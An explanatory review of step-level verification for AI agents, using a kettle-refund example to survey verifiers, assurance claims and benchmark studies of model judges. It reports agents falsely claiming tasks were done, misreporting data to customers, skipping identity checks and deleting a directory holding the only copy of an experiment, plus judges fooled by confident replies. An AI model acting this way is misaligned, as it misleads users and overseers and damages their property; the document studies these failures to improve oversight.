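# Step-level verification of AI agents: does checking each action give assurance?

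## Agents, steps and verifiers

In step-level verification, a verifier judges each action an AI agent takes against stated criteria, whereas most benchmarks assess only the result. Supporters expect the method to catch faults that a good result hides, and to catch some of them before they do harm. Critics reply that it only moves the problem of trust to the verifier, which is often another language model.

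In this field, an agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is any function, such as a database query or a payment, that the model can call by writing a request. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next action. A step is one action and the result that comes back, called an observation. A trajectory is the full ordered record of a run, from the initial request to the final reply.

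*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) puts this in symbols. The request is o₀, step t consists of an action aₜ and an observation oₜ, and the trajectory after t steps is Hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). The verifier is a function v that takes the trajectory so far and returns a score, Sₜ = v(Hₜ). In wider use, a verifier is anything that passes or fails a step or a run, and it may read only part of the trajectory or information beyond it.

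### A refund in six steps

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked and ask for a refund. The shop's agent can access customer accounts, orders, the written refund policy and the payment system. An uneventful run looks like this.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify the customer by e-mail address and postcode | Both match the account |
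| 2 | Look up the order | One kettle, $40, delivered 12 days ago, credit card |
| 3 | Read the refund policy | Refunds within 30 days of delivery, to the original payment method; above $100 a supervisor must approve |
| 4 | Check eligibility by counting the days since delivery | 12 days, within the limit |
| 5 | Refund $40 to the credit card | Payment system reports success |
| 6 | Reply that the refund is on its way | None; the run ends |

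The run is invented, but it resembles the tasks in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy and can access the database only through tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark's scoring as a comparison of the database's final state with a target state. This is an outcome check, which evaluates only the final state or the final reply.

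If the agent skips step 1, the refund still goes to the right card, the database ends in the correct state, and the outcome check passes. But the shop has discussed an order and moved money for someone whose identity it never checked. A step check, meaning a verdict on an individual action, could catch this because the missing verification is visible in the record at step 2. How often such checks succeed in practice has to be measured.

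### Where a check sits and what it reads

A check on step 5 can come before or after the payment. A verifier that runs before the payment reads the proposed refund and whatever the agent has gathered so far, and it can stop the money from leaving. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, calls this verifier a gate and notes that it can refuse an action but cannot make one happen, so a gate on the payment won't help if the agent refunds the customer and never replies. A check after the payment can also read the payment system's response and detect that $400 went out instead of $40, but by then the money has gone. A check at the end of the run can read the whole record and detect omissions, but it can no longer prevent anything.

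Waiting for a verdict before every action slows the agent down. Lara and Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen* presents a Microsoft library that, for tool calls that can be undone, runs its verifiers alongside the agent and interrupts it only when a verifier finds an error.

A verifier's position also determines what it can read. It may have access to only the reply, to the full trajectory, or to the live system. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the words "Your flight has been booked". The agent may say this even if the database contains no reservation.

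Huang states the general limit. If a verifier receives identical input in two cases, it must give both the same verdict, so when the correct verdicts differ, it gets one wrong. In the kettle case, a run that skips step 5 can end with exactly the same reply as a run that includes it, so even a better judge of replies can't tell them apart without the payment record. The trajectory can also be insufficient. If the warehouse had entered the wrong delivery date, the agent's record would look sound, and only evidence from outside it would expose the mistake.

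### Who does the checking

An ordinary program can check the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method. In Lara and Sharma's example, a language model extracts this rule from the written policy and the system generates Python code for it. At run time, the code compares the payment method in the proposed refund with the one on the order. Interwhen can also generate verifiers in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A proof checker accepts a derivation only if every line follows by the rules of logic. The shop could use one to establish that its refund code never pays out more than the order total, whatever the order, whereas a test would establish this only for the orders tried.

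Neither tool can check whether the reply at step 6 explained the refund clearly. The shop needs a person or a model judge (a language model used as a verifier) for that. Anthropic's guide lists the trade-offs. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid work that does not match the expected pattern. Model judges can grade open-ended material, but their verdicts vary from one call to the next, and developers have to calibrate them against human graders. People are slow and expensive.

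Reproducible verdicts can still be wrong. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building verification into agents, notes that a deterministic check passes any fault its rule does not cover. The payment-method program would approve a $400 refund for a $40 kettle every time. Scores from model judges have a different weakness. Sadhuka and colleagues observe that a score of, say, 0.9 does not determine how often a decision based on it will be wrong. Their method uses runs with known outcomes to choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the false-alarm rate (the share of sound runs the verifier flags) below a chosen level.

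### From mathematics to agents

The practice of judging steps developed in research on mathematics. Language models had begun to write out their reasoning before answering, and some right answers turned out to rest on wrong reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used grade-school word problems to compare training on final answers with training on the reasoning itself. The rates of wrong answers were similar, at 23.5% after training on answers and 22.3% after training on human-written solutions. But among solutions that reached the right answer, human annotators found a faulty step in 12.4% of those from the best model trained on answers alone, against 3.8% of those from the best model trained on steps. These figures are rough, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both annotators must see the error and 22.8% if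 one is enough.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to harder problems and on a much larger scale. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The team trained a reward model, which scores another model's output, to predict those labels. They multiplied its probabilities for the individual steps to score each whole solution. Choosing the top-scoring solution from a large pool gave the right answer on 78.2% of test problems, more than a reward model trained on final answers achieved. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which could have affected the comparison. Step feedback also gave better results when the team repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, with identical solutions and with the large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers.

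Lightman and colleagues left open whether their result would hold outside mathematics. Later work tried to make the labels less expensive. Some methods grade a step by how often continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. The more recent *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean.

An agent may be unable to undo a mistake such as refunding the wrong card or deleting a file, whereas someone solving an algebra problem can cross out a wrong line and start again. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent runs with human labels on every step, gives this as the main reason why agents need accurate step checks. Agents also work in environments they do not fully know, must follow policies, and deal with users whose claims may be false. One agent in the collection goes wrong by accepting a user's claim without checking it, an error with no real counterpart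 in arithmetic.

What counts as correct is also less settled for agents. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a benchmark task as written, although it had found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the simulated customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen.

### What assurance means

Safety engineers use "assurance" in a narrow sense. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of an international standard on vocabulary, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore applies to a stated claim about an agent, not to the agent in general. The claim must name a property, the conditions under which it holds, the period, and how much uncertainty is tolerable. For the shop, a claim might be that over the next three months, with the present model, policy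 and tools, fewer than one refund in 10,000 will go to a payment method other than the one on the order. An assurance case is the document that argues from evidence to the claim in a form others can audit. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) stresses that test results become assurance only when someone has set out why they support the claim.

A high benchmark score can fall short of this in two ways: it may measure the wrong property, or it may rest on too few cases. Huang describes a telecom agent that restored a customer's line against policy after reading that the contract had ended. It received full marks because the benchmark checked only whether it handed over to a human at the end. In the same set of runs, covering 114 tasks, the agent never broke the rule of making at most one tool call per message. If the true violation rate per task were p, the chance of 114 clean tasks would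 be (1 − p)¹¹⁴, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 2.6%. The perfect record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 2.6%. By the same calculation, the shop's one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent tasks without a violation, and those tasks would have to resemble its customers' actual requests.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore argue that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, and that engineers must also understand how the critical parts of a system work internally. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they urge engineers to focus more on assuring the use of AI within a whole system and less on making the model safe by itself (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). For example, a hard limit on refunds in the payment system would support the shop's assurance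 case whatever the model does.

A passed check establishes even less. When the program approves step 5, the shop learns that the payment method in the request matches the one on file. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) lists questions that a check on a single step leaves open, and they apply here too: whether the rule was the right one, whether its assumptions about the surroundings hold (here, that the file is accurate), and what the pass implies about how the whole system operates.

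### The relocation claim and the case for layers

Critics of step-level verification argue that it moves the need for trust rather than removing it. Under this thesis, called the relocation claim, trust moves to the verifier, its criteria, or the reference labels, which are the verdicts that developers treat as correct when they score a verifier. This is a stronger claim than that a pass proves little.

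Suppose a shop allows refunds "within 30 days" without specifying when the period starts. The shop means from delivery, but the agent counts from purchase and refuses a customer who is entitled to a refund. A model judge that interprets the phrase as the agent does will pass the refusal. If the shop replaces the judge with a program, a person or a model has to turn the phrase into code and may misread it in the same way. A proof checker guarantees only that the code meets a formal statement, which someone also had to write. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, finds this pattern in Safe, a system that checks each step of a model's reasoning in Lean. The proofs are sound, but a language model writes the statements they prove. Yin calls the problem trust recursion. Testing the judge against human labels doesn't end it, because the labellers also had to interpret the phrase.

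*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that when models are asked which criteria a model can safely judge, they agree where the answer is obvious and are wrong together where it matters. It argues that a better judge would not solve this, because the judge's own competence is in doubt. The strongest form of the relocation claim is therefore that no chain of checks deserves more confidence than the unchecked judgement at its end. The word "verified" may even do harm if people take it to cover that judgement too.

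Defenders of layered checking accept that every chain of checks ends in something unchecked, but they argue that less has to be taken on trust at the end of the chain than at the start. A few lines of code that compare two payment methods are far easier to get right than an agent's conduct in every conversation, and Lara and Sharma note that people can review such code once before it is used on many runs. Yin, who supplies the critics with their best example, also holds that the chain can stop at evidence whose errors have a different source from the agent's, such as a measurement or the result of executing a program.

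The defenders' other argument is that several imperfect checks together can catch failures that one would miss. Anthropic borrows the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which every layer has holes and a failure gets through only where the holes line up. Huang proposes a ledger that records, for each requirement, whether the evidence establishes it, addresses it without establishing it, or does not address it. To avoid double counting, two checks that learned from the same labels count as one source of evidence. In the telecom runs, each of four checking methods flagged cases that the other three missed. A gate could also guarantee that one prohibition was obeyed, provided that every relevant call passes through it.

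## What a step check detects that an outcome check misses

A verifier is useful only if it flags a larger share of faulty runs than of sound ones. The share of faulty runs it flags is its catch rate, which many papers call recall or sensitivity. The share of sound runs it flags is its false-alarm rate. Neither rate means much alone. A verifier that flags every run has a perfect catch rate, but the kettle shop would learn nothing from it and would still have to investigate every refund.

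A judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate can mislead, even together, if the faulty and sound runs in a test involve different kinds of case. Suppose a judge flags 60% of all refunds, regardless of whether they are correct, and never flags a refusal. If every faulty run in the test is a refund and every sound run is a refusal, the judge catches 60% of the faulty runs and raises no false alarms, although it cannot tell a good refund from a bad one.

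Paired discrimination removes this distortion. The tester takes a sound run, introduces a single fault, and gives the judge both versions separately. Let J(τ) be 1 if the judge flags run τ and 0 if it passes it. Over n pairs, each made up of a faulty run τᵢ and its sound original τᵢ⁰, paired discrimination is

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [J(τᵢ) − J(τᵢ⁰)].

A perfect judge scores +1. A judge that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0. The refund judge also scores 0, because it flags 60% of the faulty refunds and 60% of their originals.

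### A support desk with planted faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used this measure to compare judges that read only an agent's reply with judges that read every step. The agent handles refund requests at a simulated support desk, much like the kettle shop, using seven tools. Its written procedure requires it to identify the customer, find the order and the applicable refund policy, and check eligibility before it pays. It must refund exactly what that check authorised, and its reply may state only what the record supports. If the customer is not eligible, the agent must escalate the case. Like a real payment service, the payment tool will issue a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, so skipping the check produces no error message.

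The agent is a script that always follows the procedure. Mohammadi's software creates each faulty run by changing the script's actions at one step and replaying the edited version, so every observation still comes from the simulated system. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Because the software made every fault, the labels are exact and nobody had to annotate the steps by hand.

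Mohammadi calls faults loud when they leave the customer with the wrong refund or a missing escalation. A check of the final database state would catch all 125 loud faults. It would catch none of the other 175, which are silent because the case still ends in the correct state.

Five judges assessed the 400 runs. The first was a program with eight rules. The second was Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters (14B), which read only the request and the reply. The third, the step judge, was the same model reading the full trajectory with instructions to check each step. The fourth was a majority vote over three samples from the step judge. The fifth was a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (8B), which received the same step instructions. The table compares the two 14B judges that gave a single verdict per run, with paired discrimination in brackets.

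| Fault | Final state | Reply | Reply-only judge: catch rate | Step judge: catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Correct | Unchanged | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Correct | Unchanged | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Correct in half the runs | Unchanged | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
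| Refunds an unauthorised amount | Wrong | Unchanged | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Wrong | Changed | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Correct | Changed | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| None (false alarms on 100 clean runs) | Correct | Original | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge flagged three quarters of the wrong refunds but detected none of them. In the first four rows, the reply is identical to the one in the clean run, so the judge received the same text twice and gave the same verdict twice. Its catch rates there therefore reflect how often it flags clean runs. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, but none of 50 clean escalations in three of the other scenarios, so faults that can occur only in refund cases appeared easy to catch. When Mohammadi reran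 the same prompt in October on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the catch rates on these four types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

Sorting the faults by seriousness doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but after pairing, these figures shrink to +0.39 and +0.05. The unpaired figures alone would suggest that the judge misses technicalities but notices real damage.

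The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the clean runs. In 125 of those 200, the final state was also correct, so neither kind of outcome check could have detected the fault. This is the study's strongest evidence that step checks detect faults that outcome checks miss. For the five fault types that consist of an action the agent took, the judge also named the exact step in all 209 runs it flagged. It was worse at identifying the type of fault, which it got wrong in 29% of its detections.

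The step judge missed most invented promises. The software added one of four sentences to an otherwise correct reply, and the judge caught only 9 of 50 cases. It flagged an invented €10 voucher every time, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although the record contains no subscription. In its written reasoning, the judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure. Missing information can't explain the error, because the judge had the full record and an explicit rule against unsupported statements. A majority vote tripled the cost without helping, since in 32 of the vote's 42 misses none of the three samples had flagged the run.

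A judge can have a high catch rate without being able to tell faulty runs from clean ones. The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its catch rate was 99% but its paired discrimination was −0.01. It still named the correct step in 222 of its 297 detections, so its output contained some information about the faults even though its verdicts contained none. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found a similar tendency when judges reviewed more planned actions per call. The judges rejected more of the actions but were no better at telling good ones from bad.

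### What the judge sees and what it is asked

Of the two 14B judges, the step judge was shown more and was also instructed to look for different things. To separate these effects, Mohammadi published predictions for the main comparisons, then tested all four combinations of view and instructions. This second test added the 41 clean originals left out of the first, so every fault was paired with its original.

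| What the judge reads | What it is asked to do | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

A judge has to see the steps to catch faults that leave the reply unchanged. Telling it to check each step doesn't help if it can read only the reply. The instruction to check each step also matters, but less where money is at stake. The judge that saw every step but was asked only about the reply still caught all 100 refunds that the agent made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. It caught 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Seeing the steps made no measurable difference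 for faults that change the reply.

### When faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in this test were faulty. In a working shop the share would be much lower, and false alarms would then matter more. What the shop needs to know is the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are right. If a share π of runs is faulty, the catch rate is c and the false-alarm rate is f, then

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

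Suppose 5% of runs are faulty, or 500 in 10,000. The step judge catches 86% of faulty runs overall, so it would flag about 428 of them. If it never flags a sound run, its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is 1.00. It raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate, it would also flag about 344 of the 9,500 sound runs, and its precision would fall to 0.55. The reply-only judge, at its observed rates, would have a precision of 0.09.

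More clean runs would narrow this range with little effort. By the same method, 1,000 clean runs without a false alarm would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at about 0.37% and, assuming the same catch rate, the precision at about 0.92 or higher.

The false-alarm rate may be higher in other settings. Mohammadi's clean runs all come from one six-step script with a single branch, so the judge was never tested on a correct run that took an unusual route. *CompliBench* (2026) also plants faults, but it uses longer conversations between customers and agents and labels every turn. Even leading models reached only modest accuracy on it. They flagged too many compliant turns and missed violations, mainly because they misjudged which guideline applied. A model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat them after training on the benchmark's data, so the 8B judge's failure at the support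 desk may not reflect a general limit of small models.

### Faults that agents make themselves

Agents may fail in ways that planted faults don't cover, so Mohammadi let the 14B model handle 60 requests itself. The rule program and an outcome check found fault with 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step judge flagged only 6 of these runs, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests.

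The difference is in how the runs end. A planted early stop ends with a message that the agent is looking into the matter, which shows that the work is unfinished. In the seven runs the step judge missed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing else, and sent an answer that reads as if the problem were resolved. The judge was the same model as the agent, which may have contributed to the misses.

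The reply-only judge did better on these 13 faulty runs, flagging 11. But it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed, while the step judge flagged 4. Those 4 may not all be false alarms, because each contains a repeated call, which the rule program does not treat as a fault. Subtracting each judge's flag rate on passed runs from its rate on faulty runs gives about 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step judge. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the two judges, and the runs have no clean originals to pair them with. Still, the step judge's large advantage on planted faults does not appear in these runs.

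*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines a closely related failure, the false success, in which the agent tells the customer that it has completed a task when the system's state shows otherwise. The study is larger, covering 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failed runs in the airline and retail domains, but 3% in the telecom domain, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the device. The difference suggests that an independent check discourages false claims, but the evidence comes from one domain and 15 cases.

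Model judges were poor at finding these runs. Advani measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5. Advani tested five judge models under several sets of instructions. Judges told to go through the run turn by turn scored between 0.46 and 0.59, and those given the benchmark's own task specification scored at most 0.63. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the agent's closing message. The judges appear to have treated confident language as evidence of completion, and they rated false successes as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

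This result comes from a different task than the step judge's perfect record on most planted faults, so the two need not conflict. Mohammadi's judge had a short written procedure and had to find a visible departure from it. To expose a false success, a judge must notice that an action is missing or did not have the effect the agent claims. Detecting an invented promise also requires comparing the reply with the record, and the step judge failed on those as well.

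Advani got better results with a much simpler method. Classifiers trained on word patterns in labelled runs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. When flagging the most suspicious tenth of runs, one classifier caught 72% of false successes, against 13% for the best judge. These percentages overstate the gap, because the reported precisions imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. The judge could therefore catch at most about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of its runs. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it does not depend on the share of false successes.

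The classifiers have learned what false successes tend to look like, but they cannot check whether a refund took place. Their AUROC fell to 0.70 or below when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse. Half of the alarms were wrong at the 10% setting. Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the system's state directly when more is at stake.

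### Judges that can query the environment

A judge can make that comparison itself if it has tools. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each run to restore the system's final state so the judge could inspect it. For the web tasks, the judge could search for evidence online.

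Access to the environment raised the F1 scores of both models tested this way, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain varied widely by task. For GPT-5-mini, it was 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on one set of database tasks. More rounds of interaction also helped, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

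Several judges without tools had F1 scores below 67, which is what a judge would score by labeling every run positive on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. Tools also did not make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

The labels in *AJ-Bench* mostly record whether the agent completed the task. The benchmark therefore shows that a judge can check outcomes better by inspecting the system. It provides little evidence about whether such a judge would notice a skipped identity check, which leaves no trace in the final state.

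### Successes that hide violations

How often do agents reach the right result in the wrong way? Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a corrupt success. They tested three agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. A run kept its success only if it also passed six further checks. These cover whether the agent

- followed the policy
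- described the policy correctly
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions.

| Agent | Domain | Reported success | Success with no violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
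| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra checks change which agent ranks higher. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 has a higher reported success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but a lower one once violations are counted. Counting violations lowers measured reliability across repeated attempts even further. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

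In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary calling the customer a Gold member. The run received full marks on the benchmark because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In another run, the agent rebooked a flight correctly but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m., when the record listed 11 p.m.

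GPT-5 made these judgements and was also one of the three agents under test. Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 corrupt successes it reported in the airline domain and confirmed 124, or about 95%. They also confirmed 89% of a separate random sample of 150 of its assessments. These checks give good reason to believe the violations GPT-5 reported, but much less evidence about violations it missed, because the 131 cases include only runs it had flagged. If GPT-5 tends to overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself, its 27% is too low, and checking those cases by hand would not have shown this.

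Some cases expose faults in the benchmark. In one, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked for a cancellation that the policy did not allow. The agent refused and offered a new booking instead. The customer agreed but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The benchmark counted the run as a success. It would have counted the run as a failure if the agent had made this legitimate booking, because it scored any change to the database as an error. Outcome checks can therefore also penalise correct behaviour.

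Coding agents show a similar pattern at a lower rate. *AgentLens* (2026) classifies 10.7% of passing runs on a set of software tasks as lucky passes, in which the agent reached a correct result through a weak process, such as trying changes until one worked. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. This standard differs from Cao and colleagues', because an agent can search clumsily for a solution without breaking any rule.

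The size of such figures depends heavily on what counts as a violation. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) automatically extracted rules from agents' instructions and checked runs on τ²-bench against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. That is higher than any figure in the table above, but many of the breaches were minor. Claude's most common breach was to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, which usually harms nobody. Another model, o4-mini, never did this, but in seven instances it made account changes without the required identity check. Sharma and colleagues warn that if a tool reports style lapses alongside skipped security checks, people will soon ignore its alerts.

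## What makes a single step correct

A step can be correct in at least four senses. The rules may permit it, the agent may have good reason for it given what it knows, it may bring the task closer to completion, or it may belong to a run that succeeds. A step is often correct in all four senses, but in ordinary cases at the kettle shop it can be correct in some and not in others.

| Step | Permitted | Justified | Useful | In a successful run |
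|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the order under the customer's e-mail address and finds nothing, because the customer ordered under another one | Yes | Yes | Barely: it rules out one address | Yes, if the agent then asks for the other address |
| Assumes without looking that the kettle arrived within the last 30 days, and is right | Only if the procedure does not require a lookup | No | Yes, it saves a step | Yes |
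| Looks up the same order a second time | Yes | Doubtful, since the agent already has the record | No | Yes |
| Refunds $40 as store credit, then reverses this and refunds the card | No | No | No | Yes |

The empty search and the lucky guess show that a decision should be judged separately from its result. *MAGMA-GEN*, a 2026 method for training agents on their failures, does not treat a bad result as proof of a bad decision, because an action that suits the state of the task can still fail by chance.

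Useful steps can also do serious harm. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The task passed its outcome check, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Researchers who label steps have to choose among these meanings. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong given the evidence available at that point, and leads the task away from a solution. A later step can still correct the course. Because this definition excludes steps that only read information, neither the empty search nor the repeated lookup could count as an error.

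### Three labels and a rule for inherited errors

AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, is stricter about wasted effort. It contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 agent steps, each labelled by people. The runs come from five models, which attempted the same 200 tasks. A quarter of the tasks come from each of four older benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (research questions that may need the web), BFCL (tool use over several turns) and τ²-bench (customer service). Each step receives one of three labels:

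- **+1** if it is correct and clearly advances the task. Noticing an earlier mistake and fixing it also counts.
- **0** if it is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful. This covers misread results, invented evidence, policy violations, and repeating a failed action without changing anything of substance.

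This scale mixes the different meanings of "correct". A step must be useful as well as correct to get +1, while breaking a rule can be enough for a −1. The empty search would probably get 0, the lucky guess −1, and the repeated lookup 0 or −1 depending on how wasteful it seems. Issuing the store credit would get −1, and reversing it would get +1.

Whether a step counts as correct sometimes depends on convention. Fan and colleagues tell judges not to penalise an agent for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted this as a violation.

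Under a further rule, once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unaffected by it. Suppose the agent opens an old toaster order at step 2 instead of the kettle order. Reading the refund policy at step 3 can still earn +1, because the policy is the same for both. Counting the days since delivery at step 4 gets −1 even if the arithmetic is correct, and so do the refund and the reply. The rule prevents an agent from earning credit for competent work on the wrong order, but it also means that a step marked −1 does not always contain a new mistake.

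Even with this rule, the labels do not simply follow the outcome.

| Source of tasks | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-bench | 8.0% | 47.3% |

The share of correct steps can make a weak agent look better than it is. The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Suppose two agents both make their first mistake at step 4 and never repair it. One stops there, with three correct steps out of four, or 75%. The other continues to step 12, with each later step relying on the mistake, and ends with three out of twelve, or 25%. The second agent scores lower only because it took more steps after the mistake.

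### How closely judges match the labels

Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label the steps and scored them in two ways:

step accuracy = steps with the same label as the human one / all agent steps

first-error accuracy = runs with the same first −1 as the human labels / all runs

First-error accuracy counts a run as a match when neither the judge's labels nor the human labels contain a −1. In the toaster example, the human labels would be +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1. A judge that approves step 2 but gets the rest right has a step accuracy of five out of six, or 83%. It still fails on first-error accuracy because it places the first error at step 4, so someone debugging the agent would start two steps too late.

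| Judge (results published August 2026) | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |

The best model leads on both measures. It matched 81.6% of the step labels, but the published label shares imply that a judge that approved every step would match about 63%, and eight of the 20 models did worse than that. The best model's 65.8% on the other measure includes runs that contain no errors, so it is not the share of errors the model found.

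Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two models in detail and found that both leaned towards approval. The models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as +1, and had difficulty separating exploration from error. The label itself may be part of the cause, because it is often unclear whether a search was worthwhile until a later step uses or ignores what it found. The models also overlooked small factual errors in long texts, and sometimes rejected sound steps for not meeting requirements that nobody had set.

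Long runs made first errors especially hard to find. On the longest quarter of runs from each source, step accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy fell by about 11 to 22 points.

In tests that Rahman and colleagues published in September 2026, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of failed software-engineering runs, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of failed runs and about 17% of sound ones. A developer who switches judges may therefore see the number of alarms change sharply even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

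### Which step went wrong?

To repair an agent, a developer needs to know where a failed run went wrong, but researchers define that point differently. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of written reasoning, records the first false step, whether or not it caused the wrong answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the resulting wrong count appears in an answer at step 19. The decisive error is at step 16 because step 19 only repeats the wrong count.

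In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) look for an error's origin, the earliest departure that led to the failure. They compared the origins they found with human labels in Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In 37 of the 88 runs they compared, the origin came before the step that people had marked as decisive. A Claude model identified the origins, so some of the differences may be its mistakes.

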